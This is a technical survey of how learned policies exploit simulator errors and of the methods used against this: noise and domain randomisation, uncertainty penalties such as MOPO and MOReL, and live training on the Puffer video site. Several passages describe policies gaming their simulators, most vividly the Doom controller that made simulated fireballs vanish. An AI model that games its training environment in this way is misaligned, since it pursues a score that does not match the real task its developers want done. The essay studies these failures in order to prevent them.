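The live test began with the algorithm BOLA1, which had stalled 82% more than its rival BBA. Within two days, the researchers tried over 150 settings of the two algorithms in simulation. CausalSim predicted that BOLA1 could beat BBA with better settings, while ordinary replay predicted that the retuned version would stall 34% more than BBA. In the live test on Puffer, BBA stalled 43% more than the retuned BOLA1. Alomar and colleagues report this as a 2.6-fold improvement on the original BOLA1.

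The 2.6 figure multiplies results from two trials in different periods (1.82 × 1.43 is about 2.6), and the old and new versions never ran side by side. The 43% figure is more reliable because both algorithms ran in the same randomised trial, but it covers only one retuned version on slow connections. CausalSim had predicted 58%. The shortfall could come from choosing the best of many simulated settings, from chance, or from changes in Puffer's viewers and networks between the trials.

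The method also requires that the new algorithm's actions not change the hidden conditions. This is reasonable for one viewer's video player, but a new routing policy would send the video over a different path with different conditions. A stock market also fails the requirement, because other traders may change their plans after seeing a large order.

### The errors that remain

The main objection to this view is that no simulator is perfect and an optimiser will find whatever error is left. Making a simulator more accurate on average may not remove that error. For example, adding the real corridor's slippery floor makes the delivery robot's simulator more accurate, but the robot still chooses the locked door.

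The data used to fit a simulator also tend to miss states that a policy might reach. Bjelonic and colleagues avoid all contact while collecting data, so their fit does not test how the simulator handles a foot hitting the ground. Several of the early evolved creatures exploited faults in how contact was simulated. The actuator network of Hwangbo and colleagues had an average error of 0.74 newton metres on held-out data and 0.97 on data from the trained policies, a rise of about 30%, though the ideal motor model was still far worse at 5.74.

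Defenders reply that the simulator's error needs to be small only in the states that good policies visit. Aljalbout and colleagues cite work in which models that were accurate near high-return behaviour gave better results than models trained to be equally accurate everywhere. In other work, choosing physical parameters by how well the resulting controller performed worked better than choosing the most likely values.

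The reply is right about wasted effort, but it leaves out policies that look good only in the simulator. A simulator could exactly model the corridor that the best policy takes and still send the robot to the locked door. The simulator must also not rate any bad policy above the best one.

Developers cannot know in advance which bad policies will do well in simulation, so many work in rounds. They train a policy, run it on the real machine, refit the simulator to the results and train again. This exposes actions that work better in the simulator than on the machine, but it requires live data from policies that may fail badly. Gao and colleagues would have needed over 400 recorded motions to correct all 23 joints of their humanoid, but motors overheated and two robots broke during collection. They settled for 100 recordings and corrected only the ankles.

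## View two: vary the simulator so that its details cannot be relied on

Every repair in the last section needed measurements from the live system and still left some error. On the second view, the developer accepts that error and randomly changes any detail that may be wrong from run to run. A policy that depends on such a detail does well in some runs and badly in others, so a policy that does well in all of them probably does not depend on it. On this view, a simulator can be crude as long as its errors vary between runs.

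### How much noise to add

Jakobi, Husbands and Harvey (1995), in *Noise and The Reality Gap*, built a simulator of the Khepera, a small two-wheeled robot with eight infrared sensors, and fitted it to measurements from the real robot. They evolved neural networks in the simulator for two tasks, avoiding obstacles and steering towards a lamp. They used three noise levels: none, the amount measured on the real sensors and motors, and double that amount. They did five evolutionary runs for each task at each noise level. They then loaded the networks onto the real robot and subjectively graded how closely its behaviour matched the simulation. The match varied with the noise level and was very good with the measured amount of noise.

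A controller trained without noise can come to depend on sensor readings more exact than any real sensor gives. Too much noise can also harm transfer, because the extra noise is itself an artefact of the simulator. Suppose a simulated robot gets stuck in corners, but noise in its sensors soon frees it. There is then little selection pressure for a better way out, and the real robot, with half the noise, stays stuck. Seth found that high noise promoted more complex behaviour in a simulated Khepera robot and could even speed up evolution, but this result is about learning in simulation and doesn't show that high noise helps transfer.

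### Minimal simulations

The 1995 simulator still needed careful measurement. Critics argued that for more complicated robots, a validated simulator would take more time to build and run than it saved. Evolving on real hardware was also slow. One Khepera experiment had taken 65 hours to run 100 generations. *Evolutionary Robotics and the Radical Envelope-of-Noise Hypothesis* (Jakobi, 1997) proposed modelling much less.

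He chose a "base set" of interactions that are enough for the task, such as how an infrared reading changes with the distance to a wall. A simulator also contains features with no basis in reality, because the program needs some value there. He called these "implementation aspects". A controller transfers if it relies only on the base set and tolerates inaccuracies in how the simulator models it.

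Random variation enforces both conditions. The developer varies the implementation aspects so much between trials that no controller can rely on them. They vary the base set less, but enough to cover the likely modelling error. Selection then keeps the controllers that succeed reliably across trials.

A minimal simulation does not try to model the rest of the world accurately. Jakobi's simulations used look-up tables. In one, he evolved controllers that let a Khepera robot perform a simple memory task. In another, the controllers were for a robot hanging from a gantry, which had to tell a triangle from a square through a camera and steer towards the triangle. Controllers that were reliable in simulation also worked robustly on the real robots, even though the visual conditions for the gantry robot were extremely noisy.

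Jakobi counts a transfer as successful if the real robot reliably does the task, even if it behaved differently in simulation. This criterion suits the method because a simulator with exaggerated variation can be harder than reality, in which case the gap G(π) may be negative.

### Domain randomisation as an algorithm

Domain randomisation applies the same idea to reinforcement learning:

1. Choose the simulator parameters ξ that may be wrong, such as masses, friction, motor strength and delays, and a probability distribution p for them.
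2. At the start of each training episode, draw a new ξ and set up the simulator with it.
3. Run the policy and adjust its settings θ to raise the return.
4. Repeat with new draws, so that training maximises the average return:

θ* = argmax_θ E_{ξ∼p}[J(θ, ξ)]

Because the draws keep changing, the policy cannot overfit to a few simulated worlds, as the catapult did. But its average return still depends on p. Suppose the delivery robot must commit to a route before it can see the door, and the door is open in a share q of the simulated buildings. The door route then has an average return of −12q − 60(1 − q), which beats the corridor's −20 when q is above 5/6. Training therefore still picks the door route if the developer locks the door in one building out of ten, and the exploit disappears only if the developer locks it in more than one in six.

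Robust adversarial training uses a policy's worst case instead of its average. A policy's shortfall in a simulator is how much worse it does than the best policy for that simulator, and the training picks the policy whose largest shortfall is smallest. For the delivery robot, a single building with a locked door would rule out the door route.

For linear systems with random noise, *Provable Sim-to-real Transfer in Continuous Domain with Partial Observations* (Hu, Zhong and colleagues, 2022) bounds how far a policy trained by this worst-case method can fall short of the best possible policy when run live. Apart from logarithmic factors, the shortfall grows no faster than √(δH), where H is the number of steps in the task and δ measures the complexity of the family of simulators. Ignoring those factors, quadrupling either H or δ doubles the bound.

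They also point out that an earlier theorem about ordinary domain randomisation assumes a reasonable chance of drawing a simulator very close to the real system, which is unrealistic when parameters vary continuously. If "close" means that each of 31 parameters falls in the correct tenth of its range, only one draw in 10³¹ would qualify.

### SPOTA: deciding when to stop

SPOTA, the training method of Muratore and colleagues, estimates whether a policy has seen enough simulators. One round goes as follows:

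1. Draw several simulators and train a candidate policy on them.
2. Draw several fresh sets of simulators. For each set, start from the candidate and train a reference policy on that set.
3. Run the candidate and each reference in the reference's own simulators, with identical starting states and noise, and subtract the candidate's return from the reference's.
4. Average the differences and use statistical resampling to put an upper limit on the candidate's optimality gap.
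5. Stop if this limit is below a chosen threshold. Otherwise enlarge the sets and train a new candidate.

The comparison favours the references because they trained in the simulators where the test takes place, so the estimated gap tends to be too large, which is the safe direction. But the references have to be good policies. If training gets stuck at the same poor solution each time, the differences are small and SPOTA stops too early. The references also need a lot of simulated data. With ten references and sets of equal size, only one eleventh of the data trains the policy the developer will deploy.

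SPOTA was tested on two machines. The Ball-Balancer tilts a plate to bring a ball to its centre, and each policy had 40 trials from eight starting positions. The Cart-Pole moves a cart to keep a pole upright, and each policy had ten trials. An ordinary policy trained with the manufacturer's parameter values solved both tasks in simulation, but on the real machines it failed 38 of the 40 ball trials and all ten pole trials.

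Policies trained with randomisation mostly transferred, whether they came from SPOTA or a rival method without its stopping rule. The tests are therefore better evidence for randomisation than for the stopping rule. Every policy lost more performance on the Cart-Pole, and Muratore and colleagues suspect the cause was effects missing from the simulator, such as wear on a plastic gear.

### Choosing the ranges

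SPOTA takes the distribution of simulators as given. OpenAI's *Solving Rubik's Cube with a Robot Hand* (2019) adjusted the distribution automatically during training. Training of the hand's control policy began with a single simulator. The program then repeatedly set a parameter to the edge of its current range and measured the policy's performance. It widened the range after good results and narrowed it after bad ones, so the variation grew as the policy improved. The real hand completed scrambles that needed 15 face turns in 60% of attempts, and the hardest scrambles, which needed 26, in 20%. These 2019 results do not show what robot hands can do now.

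In *Crossing the Gap*, Valassakis, Ding and Johns (2020) call OpenAI's work on robot hands perhaps one of the biggest successes of domain randomisation, but they believe such papers underplay the engineering involved. In their own study, they gave every method limited tuning and compared the results on a real robot arm. The arm had to reach a point, push a puck to a target, or tilt a plate to slide a puck to a target.

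Their simplest method, random force injection, keeps all the physical parameters fixed and adds a random force, zero on average, to the robot's joints and to the object at every time step. This leaves 7 to 13 ranges to set, depending on the task, compared with 31 to 67 for parameter randomisation. Tuning took a few hours rather than several days.

These are the success rates for policies without memory, in simulation and then on the real arm. The last column shows how often the real puck fell off the plate in the sliding task.

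| Variation in training | Reaching | Pushing | Sliding | Real falls |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 100% → 19% | 100% → 19% | 100% → 0% | 100% |
| Random parameters | 99% → 62% | 55% → 33% | 40% → 0% | 0% |
| Random forces | 100% → 86% | 100% → 81% | 78% → 14% | 57% |
| Random forces, observation noise and delays | 99% → 71% | 64% → 38% | 56% → 0% | 14% |

Valassakis and colleagues conclude that random forces did no worse than random parameters, and found no clear overall winner when they considered returns as well as success rates. The real-world figures come from 21 trials each for reaching and pushing and only seven for sliding, so 14% in sliding means one success.

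The pushing results also suggest that transfer was not the main problem with random parameters. That policy lost 22 points between simulation and reality, and the random-force policy lost 19. Most of the difference between them was already there in simulation, where the first policy had learned to push successfully only about half the time. (Each simulated score comes from the kind of variation that the policy trained with, so the simulated tests were not equally hard.)

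In this study, a policy with memory usually did worse than one without, although in principle it should do better because it can work out from recent events which simulator it is in and adapt. With random parameters, it reached the target on the real arm in 14% of trials, compared with 62% without memory. Valassakis and colleagues suggest that episodes of 6 to 8 seconds may be too short for a policy to learn much about the dynamics, or that their networks needed more tuning.

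### What variation costs, and what it misses

The usual theoretical objection is that the live system must lie inside the family of simulators. Hu and colleagues assume that it does, and SPOTA relies on the same assumption. The random-force results suggest that this objection is less serious than it sounds. The simulator in that experiment kept one set of parameters, with friction values that were partly educated guesses, so the real arm was almost certainly not among the simulated ones. The policy still reached its target in 86% of trials. A policy that has learned to correct for random pushes can apparently correct for some modelling errors too. This would not help the delivery robot, because random pushes in simulation would not teach it that the door is locked.

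The sliding task supports Gao and colleagues' complaint that randomisation makes policies cautious. When the policy was trained without variation, the puck fell off the real plate every time. When it was trained with random parameters, the puck never fell but never reached the target either. The delivery robot can become too cautious in the same way. If the developer locks the door in a quarter of the simulated buildings, the robot takes the corridor everywhere and loses 8 seconds per delivery in any building where the door is open.

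The most serious practical objection is that designers vary only what they think of. OpenAI's automatic method can widen a parameter's range, but it cannot add a parameter that nobody listed. Designers can also choose the wrong kind of variation. Early robot simulators usually gave each sensor independent noise. Meeden (1998), in *Bridging The Gap Between Robot Simulations And Reality*, showed that some groups of real sensors err together, and that transfer improved when the simulated noise did the same. A controller can cut the error to about a third by averaging eight sensors that err independently, but averaging does not help if they all err together.

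### A dancing humanoid

*From Festival Video to the Stage* (Shehata, 2026) describes a project that ran into most of these problems while teaching a 35 kg humanoid a 43-second Japanese festival dance. The project went through eleven versions of the policy, each with one intended change.

One attempt widened the random offset in the joint positions to ±0.05 radians, and the policy got worse. The replacement cut the offset to ±0.02 but varied the robot's masses and motor settings more. Several settings changed at once, so the cause is uncertain, but the solution was evidently not to reduce variation everywhere.

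The next version changed the kind of noise. Simulators commonly add a new random error to each sensor reading, and such errors average out. A real robot's estimate of its own position drifts and can stay wrong for a long time. Shehata therefore added an error that stayed constant through each training episode, up to 15 cm in position. The simulated reward fell from 40.0 to 34.9, yet the robot danced unsupported for 22 seconds on a hard floor, while the previous version had needed a foam mat and steadying hands. The different floors make the comparison imperfect, but the result is a reason not to choose between policies by their simulated reward when they trained with different noise.

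Randomisation also caused a failure. The file that carries a trained policy to the robot also holds settings such as the stiffness of each joint, which the robot's software applies to the motors. Under certain conditions, which Shehata does not disclose, the export program wrote values from the randomised training environment into this file. The robot trembled, veered and fell. No error message appeared, and each new export made the robot unstable in a different way. Restoring the correct settings took seconds and required no retraining.

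This looks just like a reality gap, but it was neither exploitation nor a fault in the policy. A developer who mistook it for a reality gap might widen the randomization ranges, which would push the leaked values even further off. Ruling it out takes little effort, since the developer only has to compare the exported settings with the robot's intended ones.

Training varied the floor's friction and bounciness but never its softness, and the robot kept falling on foam. Shehata suggests varying softness too but had not tried it. Changing the choreography to use smaller leg movements and keep the robot on the spot produced the first version to finish the dance three times in a row on a hard floor. A later version danced for 9.7 minutes without support. Each version had fewer than ten recorded trials, so the study is better evidence of what can go wrong than of how often it does.

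### Language agents

Liu and colleagues argue that developers should train language agents in the same way, but they do not test the proposal. Developers would reword requests, add typing errors, and offer decoy tools that share the right tool's name but have empty or wrong descriptions. Tool calls would sometimes time out or return an incomplete answer. Training would start with mild disturbances, make them more severe, and reward an agent for recovering after a failed call. Zhou, Yuan and colleagues, who ran the tool-error tests described earlier, also propose a domain-randomised training recipe for tool-using agents, in *When Simulation Lies* (2026).

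Choosing the variation is harder here than in robotics. An engineer can look up plausible friction values for rubber on concrete, but no table lists the ways a user might phrase a request or a web service might fail. The variation must also leave the right action unchanged, or the training signal becomes wrong. Renaming a tool in every episode is safe and forces the agent to read the description, but changing the tool's price might make a different tool the right choice.

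Variation also does not remove leakage from a frozen environment. A developer can change the layout and wording of a web snapshot in every episode, but the model can still read the answer in any article that gives it away.

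## View three: limit how hard a policy is optimised against the simulator

Domain randomisation protects a policy only from errors in the properties that the designer thought to vary, and nobody can list a learned simulator's errors in advance. The third view is that developers should assume every simulator is wrong somewhere and restrain the optimiser, so that a policy gains little by entering states where the simulator may be wrong.

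To limit optimisation, the developer needs only a rough idea of where the simulator is unreliable, not knowledge of what the error is. For a learned simulator, the training data gives some indication of where that is, so most work on this view uses learned simulators.

### Playing Doom inside a neural network

Ha and Schmidhuber (2018), in *World Models*, trained an agent for a level of the video game Doom without letting it practise in the game. Monsters throw fireballs from across a room, and the score is the number of time steps the player survives, up to 2,100 (about a minute). The procedure had five steps:

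1. Play 10,000 games with random actions and record them.
2. Train one network to compress each frame into 64 numbers.
3. Train a second network to predict a probability distribution for the next frame's numbers, and whether the player dies.
4. Use an evolutionary search to train a small controller entirely inside the second network's predictions.
5. Run the controller in the actual game.

In early experiments, the controller found movements that stopped the simulated monsters from firing. When a fireball began to form, certain movements made it vanish. The controller could also read the second network's internal memory, which made these exploits easier to find. *AI Finds A Way* (2026) retells the case under the heading "Playing the Model, Not the Game".

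The remedy was to raise the temperature, a setting that controls how random the sampled predictions are. At a low temperature the network nearly always produces the likeliest next frame. At a higher one, a movement that extinguished a fireball in one run may not do so in the next. These are the average scores at each setting:

| Temperature | Simulated score | Actual score | Gap |
|---|---|---|---|
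| 0.10 | 2,086 | 193 | 1,893 |
| 0.50 | 2,060 | 196 | 1,864 |
| 1.00 | 1,145 | 868 | 277 |
| 1.15 | 918 | 1,092 | −174 |
| 1.30 | 732 | 753 | −21 |

A random policy scored 210 in the actual game, and the best agent on a public leaderboard scored 820. Anyone choosing by simulated score would have picked the 0.10 agent, which scored lowest of the five in the actual game.

Most of that agent's gap at 0.10 is ordinary shift rather than exploitation. The simulated monsters never fire at that setting, whatever the agent does, so a random policy would also have scored close to 2,100 in the simulator, and the agent had almost nothing to learn from in training. The vanishing fireballs are a clearer case of exploitation because only particular movements made them vanish.

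Raising the temperature is a crude way to limit exploitation because it makes the simulator's correct predictions less reliable along with its wrong ones. At 1.30, the simulated game was so hard that the score in the actual game fell, although it also varied much less from game to game. Ha and Schmidhuber also needed the actual game to find that 1.15 was the best setting.

### Disagreement as a sign of ignorance

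A more selective restraint applies only where the simulator lacks data. In *Model-Ensemble Trust-Region Policy Optimization* (2018), policies trained in a single learned model often exploited regions where the model had seen few examples. An ensemble, meaning several models trained for the same job, can help to locate those regions:

1. Train several networks on the same record, each with different starting weights and a different sample or ordering of the data.
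2. Give all of them the same state and action.
3. Treat a large disagreement between their predictions as a sign that the record does not settle what happens next.

The networks' predictions are close where the record holds many similar examples, because every network has to fit them. Where it holds none, the networks can fit the record equally well and still differ. For example, networks trained on logs of careful drivers will give close predictions for a gentle bend at low speed. At twice that speed, one may predict that the car holds the road and another that it skids.

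Disagreement between the networks measures uncertainty that more data would reduce, not randomness in the system itself. Networks trained on enough throws of a die will all assign each face a probability of one in six, although none of them can predict the next throw.

### Penalising uncertain steps

MOPO, introduced by Yu, Thomas and colleagues (2020), in *MOPO*, is a method for offline reinforcement learning, in which a policy learns from a fixed record and cannot try anything out. It trains an ensemble on the record and then trains the policy inside the ensemble with a penalised reward:

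r̃(s, a) = r(s, a) − λu(s, a)

Here u(s, a) is the estimated uncertainty about taking action a in state s, and λ sets the strength of the penalty.

The gap between a policy's simulated and live return is the sum of its one-step errors, where each error is the amount by which a wrong prediction inflates the value of the next state. If the penalty λu is at least as large as the error at every step, the penalised return of any policy is no higher than its live return, however hard it was optimised.

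Yu and colleagues also prove that the policy π̂ with the highest penalised return satisfies, for every policy π,

J_live(π̂) ≥ J_live(π) − 2λU(π)

where U(π) is the total discounted uncertainty that π meets in the simulator. The policy that collected the record should meet little uncertainty, so π̂ should do about as well as that policy or better.

The guarantee requires a very strong penalty. If rewards are at most 1 and the discount factor is 0.99, the theoretical value of λ is 99, so an uncertainty of 0.01 cancels almost the whole reward for a step. In practice the developer picks a smaller λ, so the guarantee no longer applies.

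The choice of λ can reverse a decision. Suppose the driving simulator predicts a reward of 10 for taking a bend at a familiar speed and 14 for taking it much faster.

| Action | Predicted reward | Uncertainty | Penalised, λ = 0.5 | Penalised, λ = 2 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Familiar speed | 10 | 0.5 | 9.75 | 9 |
| High speed | 14 | 4 | 12 | 6 |

The policy takes the bend fast when λ is 0.5 and keeps to the familiar speed when λ is 2, with the switch at about 1.14. The larger value prevents a crash if the real car would skid, but loses 3 points at every bend if the real reward for high speed is 13. The developer cannot tell from the record which is true, because nobody in it drove that fast.

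Yu and colleagues compared MOPO with the same kind of training without a penalty on 12 recorded datasets from simulated walking and running machines. On a scale where a random policy scores 0 and an expert scores 100, MOPO averaged about 37 and the unpenalised method about 24. MOPO did better on 11 of the 12 datasets.

### Ending the run in unknown regions

MOReL, which Kidambi, Netrapalli and colleagues (2020), in *MOReL*, developed at about the same time, replaces the gradual penalty with a cut-off:

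1. Train an ensemble of four networks on the record.
2. For each state and action, find the largest distance between any two of their predictions.
3. If it exceeds a threshold, treat that state and action as unknown and send the simulated run to an extra state called HALT.
4. Keep the run in HALT, where every step earns a large negative reward.
5. Train the policy in this altered simulator.

Without the cut-off, policies for three of the four simulated machines often got worse after a few hundred updates. Stopping earlier would have avoided the decline, but a developer without live data could not have seen when it began. With the cut-off, performance rose almost steadily, and the score in the altered simulator never went far above the score in the physics engine that stood in for the live system. The MOReL and MOPO experiments both used a physics engine in this way.

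The negative reward in HALT matters when ordinary rewards can be negative. The delivery robot loses a point for every second it spends on a delivery. If a run ended with a reward of zero when the robot entered unknown territory, the robot would stop losing points, and the policy would learn to seek out such territory. *Manifold-Constrained Energy-Based Transition Models for Offline Reinforcement Learning* (2026) describes a recent method related to MOReL that ends uncertain runs with a reward of zero. This discourages a policy only when it would otherwise have earned positive rewards.

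Unlike a cut-off, a gradual penalty lets a policy take a few uncertain steps to reach a better region. Even so, MOReL, which uses a cut-off, averaged 64 on the 12 datasets, while MOPO, which uses a gradual penalty, averaged 37. The two methods also differ in how they estimate uncertainty and train the policy, so the comparison does not show that cut-offs are better in general.

### Short imagined runs

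The unpenalised method in the MOPO comparison was MBPO, from Janner, Fu and colleagues (2019), in *When to Trust Your Model*. It restrains the policy by limiting how long it spends in the simulator, and was designed for developers who can keep collecting live data:

1. Run the current policy in the live system and add the results to the record.
2. Retrain an ensemble on the record.
3. Pick many real states from the record and run the policy from each of them for k simulated steps.
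4. Update the policy on the simulated steps, and repeat.

Errors have little time to compound in a short run. The policy can still learn long tasks, because the starting states come from every stage of the task and a separate network estimates the return from the point where the run stops.

Janner and colleagues tested different run lengths on a simulated one-legged hopper. The best schedule raised the run length, k, from 1 to 15 steps during training, and one-step runs kept much of the benefit. Runs of 200 steps gave worse policies, and runs of 500 steps were too inaccurate for effective learning. With short runs, the hopper's returns in the learned simulator closely matched those in the physics engine, and on the other machines the learned simulator tended to underestimate the return. They conclude that a policy may not exploit the simulator at all if the runs are short enough.

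Fresh data also contributed to this result, because each round of live runs exposes actions that the simulator overrates. In the offline comparison, which had no new live data to correct the simulator, the same method did much worse than MOPO on most of the data. *Trust the Model Where It Trusts Itself* (2024) adapts MBPO by estimating where the model is reliable and varying the length of simulated runs accordingly.

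### The Robotic World Model and RWM-U

Later work on legged robots went back to long runs. *Robotic World Model* (Li, Krause and Hutter, 2025) uses a learned simulator that takes in the last 32 observations and actions, or 0.64 seconds of motion. During training, the simulator predicts eight steps ahead from its own output, which exposes it to its own errors before a policy trains on it. The policy then trains on simulated runs of a hundred steps, because the chosen learning algorithm needs long runs. Li and colleagues warn that a policy can exploit the simulator's errors and that long runs make this worse. The basic method keeps collecting new data with the current policy, and the resulting policies ran on a real ANYmal and a real humanoid.

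Their follow-up, *Offline Robotic World Model* (2025), removes the fresh data and adds a penalty. The system is now called RWM-U (RWM-O in an earlier version). Five output networks share one recurrent network, which carries the memory of past steps. The average of their predictions becomes the next state, and their disagreement becomes u in MOPO's formula. Training runs 4,096 simulated robots at once.

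Li and colleagues trained policies for ANYmal at several values of λ:

- At 0.5 or less, the policy earned high rewards in the learned simulator but then fell, collided with things or could not walk when they tested it outside.
- At 1.0, it walked, and its progress in the simulator matched its performance in the test.
- At 2.0 or more, it often stood still or made small, useless movements.

The researchers call the test conditions "real" dynamics but do not say that they used hardware for this comparison. In a separate experiment, they collected about an hour of data on a physical ANYmal and used it, without a physics simulator, to train a policy that walked on the robot. They provide a video but no score. The data came from an expert policy that never fell, so the learned simulator only had to be accurate for ordinary walking, and the penalty kept the new policy close to that kind of walking.

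### What restraint depends on

A penalty works poorly when the uncertainty estimate misses the simulator's errors. Suppose all the networks in the driving example wrongly predict that the car holds the road at high speed, so both actions have an uncertainty of 0.5. High speed then scores 4 points more at every value of λ. Networks trained on the same record can easily share a mistake like this. If the delivery robot's record comes only from office hours, when the door is open, no ensemble trained on it will show that the door is locked at night.

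The optimiser's curse also applies to the penalised reward. Training favours policies whose errors the penalty most underestimates.

Uncertainty estimates are also less principled in practice than in the proofs. The textbook *Deep Reinforcement Learning* (2026) explains that methods like MOPO usually measure disagreement between networks, but MOPO itself used the largest standard deviation that any one network predicted. Yu and colleagues acknowledge that this measure has no theoretical guarantee. *Deep autoregressive density nets vs neural ensembles for model-based offline reinforcement learning* (2024) classes it as an estimate of the system's randomness and notes that Yu and colleagues tried no other. For RWM-U, Singh (2026) found in *Auditing a Learned Simulator for Legged Robots* that disagreement ranked errors well but understated their size by a factor that grew over the run, which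 no single λ can correct.

Defenders of this view can reply that an imperfect uncertainty estimate still helps. If u is too small by the same factor everywhere, a larger λ compensates. The experiments with MOPO, MOReL and RWM-U all used rough estimates, and the restrained policies mostly did better than the unrestrained ones.

That reply makes the choice of λ more important, and λ is hard to set without live data. In the ANYmal tests, a fourfold change in λ took the policy from falling over to standing still. Developers can reduce the risk by starting with a large λ and lowering it in stages, since a robot that stands still in its first live trial does less damage than one that falls. This approach still requires live trials, but probably fewer dangerous ones.

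Caution can also make a policy perform worse. One of the 12 datasets included recordings of an expert hopper. On that dataset, MOPO scored 24, training without the penalty scored 56, and a policy that copied the recorded actions scored 112. *Reinforcement Learning based control of Cancer Chemotherapy treatments* (2026) also states that MOPO often fails to recover expert performance even when the data contains it. MOReL scored 109 on the hopper data, so a cautious method can avoid this failure.

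Restrained policies can also outperform the behaviour in their training data. Yu and colleagues took recordings of a two-legged machine running and rewarded a new policy for jumping as well as running. The best recorded run would have scored 1,809 under the new reward. The policy trained with MOPO's penalty scored 4,017, and one trained without a penalty scored 2,971.

The record sets a firmer limit on how well a policy can perform. When Kidambi and colleagues used MOReL to train a four-legged robot, the return was 3,663 with data from a partly trained policy and 1,001 with the same amount of data from random movements. They also prove that if the best policy visits states missing from the record, no offline method can avoid a substantial loss in the worst case. Changing λ does not help, because only new data can show whether those states are worth visiting.

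## View four: train and judge on live data

A penalty or a cut-off keeps a policy close to what its developer has already recorded, so the developer can't learn whether an unrecorded action works. Supporters of the fourth view collect that information from the live system. They argue that only the live system contains every relevant detail, including the ones nobody thought to model. A policy trained there has no simulator errors to exploit.

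The argument is old in robotics. In *Artificial Life and Real Robots*, a 1991 conference paper, Rodney Brooks warned of two dangers in evolving programs in simulation for use on real mobile robots. Developers could spend their effort on problems that exist only in the simulator, and programs that worked there would almost certainly fail on a real robot because real sensing and movement are hard to simulate.

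"Almost certainly" was too strong, because within a few years Jakobi had moved controllers from simulation to real Khepera robots. But those were small machines doing simple tasks, and the internet is much harder to simulate.

### The Puffer trial

In *Learning in situ*, Yan, Ayers and colleagues (2020) tested video-streaming algorithms on real viewers. They built Puffer, a free website that streams six American television channels live and that later supplied CausalSim's test data. Puffer stores each chunk of about two seconds in ten versions, from small and blurry to large and sharp. Playback can stall if the chosen version is too large for the connection.

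Puffer assigned each viewing session to an algorithm at random, without telling the viewer which one. In just over a year it streamed 38.6 years of video to 63,508 registered users. The main trial compared five algorithms over about eight months and covered 637,189 streams, or 13.1 years of video.

- BBA, the oldest and simplest, follows a fixed rule based on how full the buffer is.
- MPC-HM estimates the connection's speed from the last five chunks and plans the next few chunks accordingly.
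- RobustMPC-HM does the same with a more cautious estimate.
- Pensieve is a neural network that learned to choose versions by reinforcement learning in a simulator.
- Fugu plans like MPC-HM but uses a neural network, trained on Puffer's own data, to predict how long each chunk will take to arrive.

| Algorithm | Time stalled | Picture quality | Variation in quality | Average time on site |
|---|---|---|---|---|
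| BBA | 0.19% | 16.56 dB | 1.11 dB | 32.1 min |
| MPC-HM | 0.22% | 16.61 dB | 0.79 dB | 30.8 min |
| RobustMPC-HM | 0.12% | 16.01 dB | 0.98 dB | 31.0 min |
| Pensieve | 0.17% | 16.26 dB | 1.05 dB | 31.6 min |
| Fugu | 0.13% | 16.64 dB | 0.74 dB | 33.6 min |

Pensieve's developers had reported that it beat BBA and both planners, in emulation and in some tests on real networks. With Puffer's viewers, it stalled slightly less than BBA but had worse picture quality. The difference in stalls may be due to chance, because the 95% margin of error on each algorithm's stall figure was between 13% and 21% of that figure. Only Fugu beat BBA on both stalls and picture quality.

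Yan and colleagues also rebuilt the kind of emulator that Pensieve's developers had used, in which browsers stream over an artificial connection that follows recorded broadband speeds. In the emulator, Pensieve stalled least and MPC had the best picture quality. These rankings did not hold for real viewers.

Some of Pensieve's weak showing came from its reward and inputs rather than from simulation. Its reward was based on the amount of data per second, which is only a rough stand-in for picture quality, and it ranked second of the five algorithms in data per second. Live training would not have corrected that reward. The other four algorithms also received the measured picture quality of every version of each chunk, which Pensieve did not.

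### Why Fugu did better

Fugu's network takes in the sizes and arrival times of the last eight chunks, the server's own statistics about the connection, and the size of the chunk it might send. It outputs a probability for each of 21 ranges of arrival time. A conventional planner then looks five chunks ahead, about ten seconds, and scores each chunk as follows:

score = quality − change in quality − 100 × seconds of stall

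The probabilities matter because stalls are rare but heavily penalized. Suppose the buffer holds 3 seconds of video, and a larger chunk would improve the picture by 2 dB but has a 95% chance of arriving in 1 second and a 5% chance of taking 4. The expected stall is 0.05 seconds, which lowers the score by 5 points, more than the better picture adds, so the planner sends the smaller chunk. If the network gave only the most likely time, the planner would expect no stall and send the larger one. When Yan and colleagues tried such a version on real viewers, the share of time spent stalled was five times as high.

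The best evidence for live data comes from a second copy of Fugu that was trained in the emulator. In a comparison covering 44,326 streams on the real site, it did far worse than the live-trained Fugu and worse than every other algorithm. The two copies differed in where their training data came from, so the data explains the gap between them in this case.

This failure was probably distribution shift rather than exploitation. Fugu's network learned how the emulator behaves, and the internet behaves differently. The network is trained to match recorded arrival times, so it gets no reward for finding a connection where the emulator is unrealistically favorable.

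Training on replayed recordings of a live system differs from training on the system itself. Yan and colleagues retrained Pensieve on connection speeds recorded from Puffer sessions and compared it with the original over a month. The retrained version did better than the original but remained significantly worse than BBA and Fugu. The mismatch in rewards may explain part of the gap. Another possible cause is the old algorithm's influence on the recorded speeds, which CausalSim corrects for. Fugu's network avoids that problem by taking chunk size as an input and learning from individual chunks that Puffer sent.

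### Why not train the whole policy live?

Pensieve could in principle have learned on Puffer itself, but the live results were too noisy. Reinforcement learning changes a policy slightly and checks whether the reward goes up, and the effect of a slight change is hard to detect when only 4% of the streams in the main trial had any stalls. Yan and colleagues calculate that it takes about two years of video to distinguish two algorithms whose true performance differs by 15%. Puffer streams about 60 days of video per day, so one such comparison would use all its traffic for about 12 days, and training needs a great many comparisons.

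Fugu avoids this by learning only to predict how long each chunk will take to arrive. Every arrival time is measured, so an hour of viewing supplies about 1,800 training examples, and the planner that uses the predictions needs no training. This works for video because the consequences of a choice arrive within seconds. It would be less useful for a policy that sets a factory's maintenance schedule, for example.

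A large live service can also collect data quickly. Yan and colleagues estimate that YouTube has over 60 million streams running at once, so it collects two years of video in about a second.

An emulator avoids most of this noise because it can run every algorithm over the same recorded connection. Vandergrift, Elelimy and White (2026), in *RL Researchers Need to Distinguish Between Solving Simulators and Using Simulators*, argue that researchers too often forget that such conveniences disappear in deployment. With a simulator, researchers can reset to any state, run a thousand copies and sample several outcomes of the same action. In a live system, they get one continuous stream of experience, and every mistake has consequences.

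Their position paper therefore distinguishes solving a simulator from using it as a proxy for deployment. Any of these tricks are acceptable when the goal is to find the best policy the simulator allows. But to find out how an algorithm would learn in deployment, researchers should give it a single copy of the simulator with no resets. For example, the learning algorithm PQN is fast partly because it can use up to 1,024 copies of a simulator. An engineer who picks it for its speed may not get that speed when it has to learn from one real machine.

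The right score also depends on whether the aim is to solve a simulator or to learn in deployment. If an algorithm learns to play well and then gets steadily worse, a researcher solving a simulator can save the best version and discard the rest. In deployment the later losses are real, so Vandergrift and colleagues recommend measures such as average return over the whole of learning.

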